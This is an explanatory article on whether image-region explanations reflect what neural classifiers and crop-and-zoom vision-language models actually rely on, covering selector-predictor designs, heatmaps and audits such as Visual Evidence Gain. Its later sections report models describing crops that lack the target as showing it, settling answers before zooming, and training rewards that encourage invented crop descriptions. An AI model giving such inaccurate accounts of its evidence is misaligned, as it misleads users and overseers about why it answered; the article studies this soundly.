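# Models that must answer from a selected image region, and whether the region explains the answer

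## What does it mean for an answer to depend only on a chosen part of an image?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "sparrow" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights which part of a picture produced a given label. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain each answer. Some train an ordinary network and afterwards compute a map of the pixels that seem to have mattered. Others build the network in two parts from the start. A selector reads the whole image and chooses a region, and a predictor computes the answer using only the pixels in that region. A radiologist or an engineer can then inspect the region, hoping that it shows the reason for the answer.

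How far the design justifies that hope depends on what "the answer depends only on the region" means, and the literature gives it several meanings.

### A land bird over water

In one example, a photograph shows a land bird over open water. A vision transformer, a common type of network for images, divides the photograph into square patches, in this case a 14-by-14 grid of 196. The selector processes all 196 patches and passes ten to the predictor, which classifies the bird as a land bird or a waterbird.

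The example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining bird photographs with new backgrounds. They deliberately made the backgrounds misleading. Only 184 of the 3,682 land birds in the training set appear over water, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), and a network that used only the background would classify about 95% of the training images correctly. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on these images. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, known as worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%.

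*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) uses Waterbirds to test a two-part model of this kind. The selector receives the whole photograph because the bird's surroundings help in finding it, though they can mislead the component that names it.

Two lines describe the system:

S = s(x)

y = g(x_S, S)

Here x is the whole photograph, s is the selector, and S is the set of ten patches it chooses. One can also write S as a mask, a row of 196 digits with a 1 for each selected patch and a 0 for each removed one. The pixels inside the chosen patches are x_S, the predictor is g, and the answer is y.

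S appears a second time, as an input to g, because the predictor usually has access to each patch's position in the photograph. Papers on text tend to leave this input out of the formula. For example, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) writes the answer as the predictor applied to the input multiplied by the mask. But the multiplication leaves zeros in place of the removed words, and a predictor can recover the mask from the pattern of zeros, so it is safer to include S explicitly.

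The predictor g does not receive the 186 unselected patches, but they can still affect the answer because the selector s uses the whole photograph x to choose the patches S = s(x).

### What the wiring guarantees

For a given mask S, unselected pixels cannot affect the output of the predictor g. If two photographs x and x′ agree on the patches in S, then g(x_S, S) = g(x′_S, S). This is the exclusion guarantee, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), a paper on text models, calls "certification of exclusion".

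We can test this on the bird by holding the mask fixed and replacing the 186 other patches with forest, grey or noise. The answer will stay exactly the same, and we know this without running the experiment because the predictor receives nothing from those patches. This holds only if the mask consists of exact zeros and ones, since a patch with a small weight can still change the answer, and if the patches are removed before the predictor mixes information across patches (early masking) rather than afterwards (late masking).

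If we put the forest in and run the whole model again, including the selector, the selector receives a different photograph. It may pick a different ten patches, and the answer may change from "land bird" to "waterbird" or back. That would not violate the guarantee, which holds for each mask separately and does not explain why the selector produced that mask rather than another.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

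A region is sufficient if the model can reach the answer from it without the rest of the image. It is necessary if removing it changes the answer. Suppose the ten patches cover the bird's head and bill, and the predictor outputs "land bird" from them, just as it would from all 196. The ten patches are then sufficient. Testing whether they are necessary means giving the predictor only the other 186. Those still show the wings, feet and tail, so the answer may well remain "land bird". In that case the head is sufficient but not necessary, and ten patches over the wing might also have been sufficient. A single patch can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when removing the tip of the bill changes the answer but the tip alone is not enough to reach it.

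Researchers who score explanations measure both properties, usually under the names sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A two-part model automatically has a weak form of sufficiency because its predictor sees only the selected region. Necessity takes extra effort. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds an opponent during training so that no useful information stays outside the selection. The removal test has two easily confused versions, and an unchanged answer means something different in each. One version gives the predictor the 186 leftover patches directly. The other blanks out the ten selected patches in the photograph and runs the whole model again, so the selector picks ten others.

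### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that papers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to people, and faithful if it matches what the model's answer depended on. Ten patches on the bird's head make a plausible explanation of "land bird" whether or not the model used them, while ten patches of open water make an implausible explanation of "waterbird" that is quite possibly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it. They also warn against accepting the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" without checking it.

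Definitions differ on what counts as depending. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg report the working standard for two-part text models: researchers accept a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the only input to the predictor. The ten patches meet this standard. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, sets a stricter one, under which an explanation should identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The ten patches fail it if replacing the water with forest changes the selector's choice and therefore the answer, because the water then influenced the output but is not in the patches. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models that explain themselves in words, proposes that a faithful explanation should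 help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who sees ten patches of head and bill will predict that a new background makes no difference, which is true of the predictor when the mask is held fixed but may be false of the whole model.

The same ten patches from the same model can therefore be faithful by one definition and unfaithful by two others, because the definitions differ on whether the selector is part of what needs explaining.

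### How a heatmap differs

The more familiar approach does not change the classifier. An ordinary network receives all 196 patches and produces an answer, and a separate procedure then colours the photograph by estimated importance. This heatmap does not restrict the network's input, so the network could use the water for this answer and can still use it for later ones.

The estimate can also be wrong. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image network with some connections permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, could not influence the label. The network still placed the correct label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular heatmap methods, highlighted parts of the bottom strip anyway. This happens because Grad-CAM adds up the network's feature maps,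 each of which records where one learned pattern occurs, and gives each map a single weight for the entire picture. If fur in the upper part of the picture matters to the label, Grad-CAM also highlights fur in the bottom strip.

A heatmap that lands on the right object is also weak evidence that the model relied on that object. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier with an extra objective meant to keep its heatmaps consistent when a scan is flipped or cropped. The brightest point then fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of scans, up from 27.24%. But on three tests that add or remove pixels and measure the change in output, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study covers only one dataset and one type of network, but a single case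 is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily rely on the region its heatmap highlights, even when the heatmap is well placed.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) calls an explanation region-faithful if the evidence it credits to a region comes from that region alone. A heatmap does not guarantee this. A predictor that receives only ten patches meets the condition for those ten taken together, at least in terms of pixels, because the mask is part of the computation and does not have to be estimated afterwards.

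### Where the idea came from

In computer vision, hard attention means that a model decides from a subset of the pixels, typically a series of small glimpses. The idea began as a way to reduce the computation needed for large images. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, modelled their approach on human eye movements. Their network picked each new location from what earlier glimpses had revealed, so no part of it read the full image. In a later model by Ba and colleagues, described in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), one component received a shrunken copy of the whole image to place the first glimpse. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, came closer to a selector and a predictor, and they presented the restriction as a gain in interpretability. Their location chooser sees a wide area, while each glimpse that counts toward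 the label covers 77 by 77 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. They argued that the wide view does not harm interpretability, since only the small glimpses count toward the label. Whether a selector's wide view harms interpretability is the main point in dispute about all such models.

In work on text, the purpose was explanation from the start. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model that extracts a few words from a beer review, called the rationale, and rates the beer from those words alone. In their example, the rationale for a five-star rating of the beer's look is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The rationale had to be short and lead to nearly the same prediction as the full review, but the model was not given labels during training showing which words to pick. About 96% of the selected words fell inside sentences that people had marked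 as describing the beer's appearance. This figure measures how well the selections agree with people's judgments, and so how plausible they are.

### Three claims under one word

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, point out that the two-part architecture guarantees reliance on the rationale alone and does not guarantee that the rationale is a plausible explanation. Between those two lies a further question, about how the region carries the answer. Someone who calls the ten patches a faithful explanation could be claiming any of the following:

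- The predictor used only the region.
- What the region shows carried the answer, and not the choice of it.
- The selector chose the region for a reason that a person would accept.

The exclusion guarantee shows only that the predictor used nothing outside the selected region. A selector could pick ten patches along the top edge for every land bird and ten along the bottom edge for every waterbird. The predictor could then identify the type of bird from the patches' positions, even if they showed only sky or water. It would have used only the region, but the region's contents would have contributed nothing. This is called encoding. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a similar case in practice, where a trained model selected a single full stop in a beer review as its rationale for a positive rating. They describe the example as cherry-picked.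 A full stop has no bearing on a beer's quality, but its presence in the selection can still mark a review as positive.

The contents of a region can be enough to produce the answer even when the region is badly chosen. If a selector passes on ten patches of water and the predictor concludes "waterbird", the claims about the predictor and about the contents both hold, but an ornithologist would see the fault and reject the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case where the fault is not visible. A film review mentions Iran and also expresses disappointment at the film's length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and then passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor has used only that word, which does mean something negative, and a reader would find the highlight convincing. Similarly, a selector that had predicted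 "waterbird" because of the water in the photograph could pass on the ten patches in which the bird looks most like a gull.

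## Why is it not enough for a model to show the region it looked at?

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Since 2025, many of these models have also been able to enlarge parts of an image while working on a question, and the enlarged crops appear in the transcript next to the model's reasoning. The model still has access to the full image throughout, so it can answer without relying on the crops. When researchers replaced the crops with random ones, some of these models answered just as well. Yet someone who sees a close-up of a bird's bill followed by the words "land bird" will naturally take the close-up as the reason for the answer, just as they would with the ten patches in a two-part model.

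### How a crop-and-zoom model works

Suppose the question is what a glove in a large photograph is made of, and the options are rubber, cotton, kevlar and leather. The model works through these steps:

1. An encoder converts the whole photograph into a limited number of vectors, which the model processes together with the question. Small details, such as the texture of the glove, can get lost here.
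2. The model writes some reasoning and then the coordinates of a box around the glove.
3. An ordinary program cuts that box out of the original file, enlarges it and returns it as a second image.
4. The crop joins the context, which is everything the model has received and written so far.
5. The model either requests another crop or writes its answer.

Most of the research models learn this by reinforcement learning. They attempt each training question several times, and training makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. The reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is right.

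Three lines describe the process:

Tᵢ = f(I, Q, earlier requests and crops)

Oᵢ = E(I, Tᵢ)

Y = f(I, Q, T₁…Tₙ, O₁…Oₙ)

In a two-part model, one part selects a region and the other answers using only the selected pixels and their locations. Here the same network does both. It writes text requesting each crop, a cropping program returns the crop, and the network answers the question with the full photograph still among its inputs. The crop adds a sharper copy of some pixels but removes nothing, so if we hold the crops and the model's own text fixed and repaint the rest of the photograph, the answer can still change. Showing the crops therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the photograph had no effect on the answer.

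A model that keeps the whole photograph after selecting a region can still answer directly from the photograph, and we can't tell from the transcript whether it did. There are good reasons to keep the photograph, though. To answer a question about the coat of one person in a crowd, the model must first find the person, and it can only recover from a badly placed crop if it can go back to the whole scene.

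### Six models with the wrong crops

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (August 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues set out to measure what influenced the answers. They draw a causal graph of the photograph, question, request, crop and answer, with an arrow wherever one can influence another. The graph has three routes to the answer. The photograph and question can affect it directly, as they would if the model had no cropping tool. The crop can affect it through what it shows. The request can also affect it, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model that has just written that it will zoom in to confirm the glove is rubber may become more confident of "rubber" because it wrote that.

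The audit tested six openly available models from 2025. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme share one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other two are the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of its successor, Qwen3-VL. The audit intervened at three levels: switching off the cropping tool, replacing every crop in a run, and replacing a single crop.

With the tool off, the model must answer directly from the photograph and the question. Comparing this with normal use shows how much the tool adds to accuracy. The researchers also tested replacing every crop. Whatever crop the model requested, they returned one of the same shape from a random place in the same photograph. The table gives accuracy in per cent on V*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in high-resolution images.

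| Model | Crops per question, normal use | Tool off | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 0.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.1 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

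DeepEyes requested about one crop per question, and its accuracy was the same whether the crop was real, random or absent. In one transcript, the researchers replaced the crop of a glove with coloured static. DeepEyes had suggested that the glove was rubber before requesting the crop, and after receiving the static it wrote that the glove had "a smooth, pliable texture". Thyme's scores also barely changed, but we can learn little from this because Thyme requested so few crops.

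Random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's accuracy by only 2.1 points on V*. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a larger set of questions about real-world scenes, they lowered it from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored with the tool off. So a model's accuracy can depend much more on its crops for one set of questions than for another.

Part of Mini-o3's fall from 87.8% to 23.6% came from a limit on requests, so the whole fall can't be taken as evidence that the model relies on what the crops show. Each run allowed at most 12 requests, and a run that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. Mini-o3's reasoning often included a statement that the returned crop did not show what it had requested, after which it made another request and got another random crop. Its average number of requests rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and 84.8% of runs reached the limit.

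To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the experiment with a forced-answer control. Once the model reached the limit, they told it that it could make no more requests and had to answer at once. Mini-o3 then scored 36.6%, so missing answers accounted for 13 of the 64 points it had lost. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they accounted for about 43 of the 61 points lost.

Wang and colleagues consider the remaining drop consistent with the loss of useful evidence, but allow that other reactions to the random crops may contribute. Those reactions must matter a good deal, because Mini-o3 scores 82.3% on the same questions with no crops at all, but 36.6% with random ones. If random crops only deprived it of evidence, its score should fall to about 82.3%. A long series of irrelevant close-ups seems to disrupt the model. Mini-o3 is sensitive to crops, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how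 much the right crops help it.

The direct route is even easier to see in a variant where every crop was a black rectangle. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black crops, twice its score with random crops. In one transcript it apologised for a technical problem with the image display, described the glove as it appeared in the original photograph, and chose rubber. A black rectangle is easy to recognise as a fault, so the model ignored it and relied on the original photograph.

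### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop changes everything that follows in the run, including later requests. To isolate one crop's contribution, the audit replaces only that crop and measures the effect immediately.

The reading works by interrupting the model. The researchers append the marker that normally opens its answer and record the probability it assigns to each option. They then compute a gap g, which is the probability of the correct option minus the probability of the strongest wrong one. A gap near 1 means the model is confident and right, and a negative gap means it favours a wrong option. They take this reading before the request, after the request and the real crop, and after the same request and a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the rise produced by the real crop minus the rise produced by the random one:

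VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

In the glove example, with invented numbers, the model gives rubber 0.45 and leather 0.35 before the request, a gap of 0.10. After the real crop, it gives rubber 0.80 and leather 0.10, a gap of 0.70. After a random crop, such as a piece of wall, it gives rubber 0.60 and leather 0.20, a gap of 0.40. The real crop raised the gap by 0.60, and the random crop raised it by 0.30. VEG is the difference, 0.30, so only half of the apparent benefit came from seeing the glove. The request text is the same in both cases, so its influence cancels out.

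The audit reports VEG on V* for three of the six models. For DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, which leaves a VEG of 0.053. Nearly nine tenths of the benefit came from making the request. For 81% of its crops, VEG was within 0.01 of zero. Mini-o3's average was about the same, at 0.063, but its crops varied much more, and 34% of them moved the gap by more than 0.1. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.198, and random crops had almost no effect on its gap.

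A low VEG can also mean that the model had little room to improve. If the gap is already above 0.95 before the request, as it was for 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops, even a perfect crop cannot raise it much. The model's average VEG on the rest was 0.55, so its crops helped a great deal when it was less confident in the answer. But in runs that ended in a wrong answer, its average VEG was −0.20, which means its chosen crops did more harm on average than random ones.

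Wang and colleagues use these readings to label a whole run "Calling Without Looking" if the gap was above 0.95 before the first request or if no crop in the run reached a VEG of 0.01. The label covers 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs on V*, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, 58.6% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 34.6% of Mini-o3's. It is a little harsh on a model that was confident and checked anyway, but even then the close-up shown in the transcript did not settle the answer. In about 58% of these runs, the model had written its final answer before it received the crop.

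In other runs a crop did help, but the model kept requesting more after it was already confident, or reached the limit. The audit calls these runs "Looking Without Planning", and they never exceed 10% of a model's runs on V*. The remaining runs form a "Calibrated" group, in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time. This group makes up 7.9% of DeepEyes's runs, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, 24.1% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 45.0% of Mini-o3's, and it accounts for most of the tool's accuracy gain. Qwen3-VL-8B gains 6.9 points on V* with the tool. Its Calibrated runs contribute 7.6 points, and the other groups' contributions are slightly negative.

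A high VEG shows that the crop contributed, but not how much the rest of the photograph contributed, because the full photograph is present in all three readings. VEG also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide for their models.

### What the models write about their crops

A user also reads what the model writes about the crops, and a sentence such as "the close-up shows a rubber glove" can be true or false. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) checked such statements in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. They call a model faithful if what it writes after a crop agrees with the crop. This definition does not cover what the answer depended on, because a model could describe every crop correctly and still answer from the whole photograph.

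In their test on V*, a model made its first request and then received either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it. A second model judged whether the next piece of reasoning treated the target as visible. Four human annotators labelled a sample of these cases, and the judge agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

DeepEyes wrote as if the target was present in 98.8% of the crops that did not contain it. It was right about nearly all the crops that did contain the target, but only because it gave the same answer for almost every crop, and its overall accuracy was 50.0%, the same as chance. Pixel Reasoner made the same mistake on 56.9% of the crops without the target. CodeV, which was trained with a reward for zooming in on the correct object, made the opposite mistake and wrote that it did not see the target in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. Rewarding a model for zooming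 in on the right place evidently does not guarantee that it learns to recognize what the crop shows.

For DeepEyes, Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason. In 88.0% of questions, its reasoning stated or clearly implied an answer before the first request, and 95.2% of those answers were kept as the final answer. When asked about the colour of a cart, for example, it wrote that the cart was green and picked the matching option before zooming in. CodeV answered this early in only 8.2% of questions, so its denials must have some other cause.

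#### How the false claims grew

The researchers also reran DeepEyes's training from its released code and examined the model every ten steps. Over 80 steps, the share of target-free crops in which it reported the target as present rose from 51.7% to 100%. Its accuracy on V* with the tool switched off also rose, from 71.9% to 83.3%.

They connect the two trends by arguing that, as training goes on, the model gets better at answering from the photograph, so fewer of the training questions require a crop. When the model can already answer a question, it earns the same reward for a correct answer whether it describes the crop accurately or invents what the crop shows. The reward doesn't encourage the model to check the crop, and the model can easily fall into the habit of confirming the answer it already has. Wang and colleagues suggest much the same cause for the failures in their audit, but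 they call it a hypothesis because nobody has yet trained matched models that differ only in the reward.

#### Choosing questions that need zooming

If easy questions cause the problem, training on harder ones should help. To train their own model, FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues generated questions about objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels in high-resolution images, and recorded where the evidence for each answer lay. Before using a question, they had the current model answer it several times from the image alone and several times with the correct crop added. They kept the question only if the crop raised accuracy by a set margin. They repeated this check throughout training, because a question that requires zooming at the start may not require it later. Only 22.6% of the questions they checked passed.

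They added a small reward for answering correctly without a crop when the model could already do so reliably. The selection depends on the model's accuracy without crops, and this reward makes that accuracy a fairer estimate of what the model can see in the photograph.

FaithTwI was 94.5% accurate at identifying whether the target was in the crop. It reported an absent target as present in 2.2% of cases and missed a visible one in 8.7%. Human annotators found that when a crop showed the wrong place, FaithTwI detected the miss and zoomed again 92.4% of the time.

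The selection of questions deserves less credit than the paper's argument suggests. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 1,000 worked examples, including some in which the first crop missed the target and the reasoning noted the miss. A version trained with those examples, but without the selection or the extra reward, scored 91.9%. A version with the selection and the reward, but without the examples, scored 51.9% and reported seeing the target in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it. That is close to DeepEyes, despite the carefully chosen questions. The examples had therefore already taught the model to recognize when a crop missed the target, and the choice of questions added a few points.

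Selection had a larger effect on whether the model zoomed at all. Without it, and with the reward for answering directly still in place, the share of training responses containing a crop request fell below 1% by step 24. Cropping also helps the finished FaithTwI, which scores 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it on HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark of very large images. But the model can answer most of those questions from the photograph alone. When it zooms in on one of them, its description of the crop may be accurate and still not be the reason for its answer.

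### When the full image is not enough

This suggests that reliance on crops depends on the question as much as on the model. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around that idea, with 300 questions about crowded scenes such as streets, bookcases, shop shelves and maps. For 99% of the questions, the decisive region covers no more than 1% of the image, and the team checked that the answer was not visible at a glance.

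They then ran models with real crops and with black rectangles of the same size. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with V* for comparison.

| Model | VisualNeedle, no tool | VisualNeedle, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops | V*, black crops | V*, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 84.3 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1 | 13.3 | 48.0 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
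| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 13.1 | 13.3 | 36.8 | 86.9 | 93.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17.9 | 15.3 | 31.8 | 86.4 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 31.2 | 75.9 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.4 | 76.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.0 | 6.7 | 22.1 | 80.6 | 93.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 82.7 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 85.3 | 92.7 |

The crops matter on VisualNeedle. When they are blacked out, Gemini 3.1 Pro (released February 2026) drops from 56.0% to 12.0%, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) drops from 31.2% to 8.3%. A majority vote among three people scored 63.0%. The weakest model gains less than four points from real crops, so not all models depend on them equally.

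Yet on V* the same nine models still answer between 75.9% and 87.4% of the questions correctly when their crops are replaced with black rectangles. These models are larger and newer than DeepEyes, and most of their correct answers on V* don't require a crop either. Whether a crop mattered therefore depends on whether the model could have read the answer from the full photograph, which a user usually can't tell from a single transcript.

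Even on VisualNeedle, Chen and colleagues show that the crops are often necessary, but not that they are sufficient. To answer a question about the clothing of one person in a crowd, a model may need the crop to see the colour and the full photograph to work out which person is meant, in which case the crop explains only part of the answer.

### Training rewards that leave the full image in place

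Several groups have tried to repair crop-and-zoom models by changing what training rewards.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, reward crops that would be enough for somebody else. During training, a separate vision-language model, the reader, receives the question and the crops but not the photograph. If it gets the right answer, the attempt earns a bonus. The obvious way to cheat is to crop almost the entire image, so the method, which they call SCCM, ties the bonus to size:

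reward = correctness + format + α · r_s · r_m

Here r_s is 1 if the reader succeeds and 0 if it fails, α is a fixed weight, and r_m is the average amount of cropped image across all attempts at the question, divided by the amount in this attempt. An attempt that uses half the average amount therefore gets twice the bonus of an average-sized one, but only if the reader can still answer. When the researchers left r_m out, the crops grew, sometimes to the whole image.

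The crops were sufficient more often than before, by the standard of the previous section. On V*, a reader could answer from the crops alone in 75.92% of cases, compared with 40.98% for Pixel Reasoner, the baseline model that Liu and colleagues built on. On HR-Bench 8K, the figure rose from 33.97% to 44.67%.

The crops are sufficient for the reader, but the reader does not produce the answer the user sees. When Liu and colleagues replaced the trained model's crops on V* with wrong ones and kept its written reasoning, accuracy fell by only 3.66 points. The same change lowered Pixel Reasoner's accuracy by 1.64 points. Planting errors in the written reasoning lowered the trained model's accuracy by 17.80 points. The test may understate the role of the crops when a run has several, because reasoning written after an early crop can still describe what the original crop showed. Even so, SCCM taught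 the model to show good evidence far more than to depend on it.

Visual Rationale Learning, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *From Illusion to Intention*, uses annotated evidence regions in place of the reader. It rewards the model for crops that overlap an annotated region and penalizes crops that miss it or repeat earlier ones. A mismatch in DeepEyes motivated the method. On V*, DeepEyes gave the right answer 89.1% of the time, but only 57% of its crops were correct. Rewarding location should narrow that mismatch, but CodeV suggests the improvement may be limited, because a model can learn to zoom in on the right object and then answer that the object is absent.

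*DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the model's answer depend on the evidence it marks. The model draws boxes around evidence without enlarging it, but the problem is the same. Each training image comes in three versions. The first is intact, and the model earns a reward for boxing the evidence and answering correctly. In the second, a mask hides the evidence, and the model earns a reward for answering "unknown". It loses points for guessing, and loses the most for a correct guess, which can only have come from something other than the evidence. In the third, the mask hides irrelevant parts and the model must answer as usual, so that it doesn't learn to say "unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

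People marked the evidence regions for 1,500 test questions. When the researchers masked those regions, the trained model abstained in 64.1% of cases and DeepEyes in 33.1%. Correct answers with the wrong region boxed fell to 5.6%, compared with 11.0% for DeepEyes. Accuracy on the intact images rose from 52.5% for the base model to 60.8% for the trained model. But the trained model still answered in more than a third of cases when the marked evidence was hidden, and it abstained only 61.4% of the time when the researchers replaced the whole image with a different one.

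*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds a similar check into the reward without teaching abstention. For each answer the model produces in training, the method blurs the internal representation of one region that probably holds the evidence and measures how much less likely the answer becomes, then does the same with several other regions of the same size. A correct answer earns more if blurring the evidence region lowers its likelihood more than blurring the others does, so the reward favours answers that come closer to needing that region. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model, average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 61.19% to 67.13%. The check runs only in training. Afterwards the model takes in the whole image, and there is no record of which region a new answer depended on.

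These methods usefully increase how often a model uses the right evidence, but they cannot supply an exclusion guarantee. A reward changes the weights of f but not its inputs, which still include the photograph I when the model writes Y. Suppose one of these models is shown the land bird over water, zooms in on the bill and answers "waterbird". Its training record might make us more inclined to blame the bill than the water, but that would be a guess based on averages over other images. We can be certain that the answering step used no water outside the crop only if the photograph is withheld from that step, as it is in a few systems.

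## How can a network be kept from seeing anything outside the region?

The model has to remove the rest of the photograph early enough, because a neural network processes an image in a series of layers that combine information from different places. By the later layers, the numbers stored at the position of the bird's bill can depend on water in the far corner, and deleting the water's positions at that point does not undo this effect.

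### How information spreads across the image

In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image. A filter three pixels wide computes each new number from a 3-by-3 square of the layer below, so numbers in the second layer depend on a 5-by-5 square of the photograph, and those in the third on a 7-by-7 square. The pixels that can affect a position make up its receptive field. Most networks also shrink the grid several times, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, has filters seven positions wide, and its receptive field is over 1,000 pixels wide by the end of the third of its four stages. Its usual input is 224 pixels wide, so every position can depend on the whole photograph, although nearby pixels tend to matter most.

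A vision transformer can mix the whole image from its first layer. It turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer updates the vectors by self-attention:

1. From each patch's vector, the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the patch's query with the key of every patch, including its own, which gives one score per patch.
3. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
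4. The layer multiplies every value by its weight, adds them all up, and adds the result to the patch's own vector.

Attention is the only step that moves information between patches, as *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) explains. The small network that follows it processes each vector separately. But ordinary softmax gives every patch some weight, so after one layer each of the 196 vectors can depend on all 196 patches. The class token can too. It is an extra vector that belongs to no patch and is often used to predict the label.

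*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured how much information about the whole image ends up in one patch's vector. The researchers ran images through DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, took the final vector of one random patch from each image, and trained a simple classifier on that vector alone. With ordinary patches, the classifier chose the correct category from ImageNet's 1,000 categories 65.8% of the time. A patch covers only 14 by 14 pixels, so much of that information must have come from outside the patch.

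About 2% of the patches had unusually large vectors, mostly in plain background areas. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, one of these vectors was enough to name the species 84.9% of the time, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary patch and 91.3% for the class token. A patch of empty sky can therefore hold most of what the network needs to name the bird. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network reuses uninformative patches as storage. When they added a few spare tokens, called registers, the large vectors disappeared. But the patches still exchange information, and the registers have to be masked too. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), registers hold mainly high-level visual concepts.

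*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) gives evidence that information about the object spreads into the background. In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the final vectors that most resembled the class token came mostly from background patches. But accuracy hardly changed when the researchers blanked out those patches in the input image, even with more than half of the image gone. The pixels there contributed little, so the class information in their vectors probably came from the object. A model that kept only the background's final vectors might therefore still name the object correctly, while the mask would show a person only background.

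### Four places to put the mask

Let h be the main body of the network, c the final layer that produces the label, and S the mask. Late and early masking differ only in the order of two operations:

Late masking: y = c(h(x) ⊙ S)

Early masking: y = c(h(x ⊙ S))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position, so a 0 in the mask erases the value at that position. In the late version, h has already processed the whole photograph.

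PDiscoFormer, a 2024 classifier, divides an image into parts and gives every position a soft weight for each part. The final representation is a weighted average of deep feature vectors. In a photograph of a bird on water, the water can still affect the answer, because the vectors on the bird already contain information from elsewhere in the image and the vectors on the water usually keep a small weight.

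*Hard masks on deep features.* Weights of exactly 0 and 1 remove the water's vectors, but not the water's effect on the bird's vectors. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues multiply the feature maps of convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt-Tiny, by binary masks. They describe the result as "what you see causes what you get". This holds for the features, since only those kept by the masks contribute to the answer. But people see the mask laid over a photograph, and a feature at the bird's position may depend partly on pixels far outside the mask.

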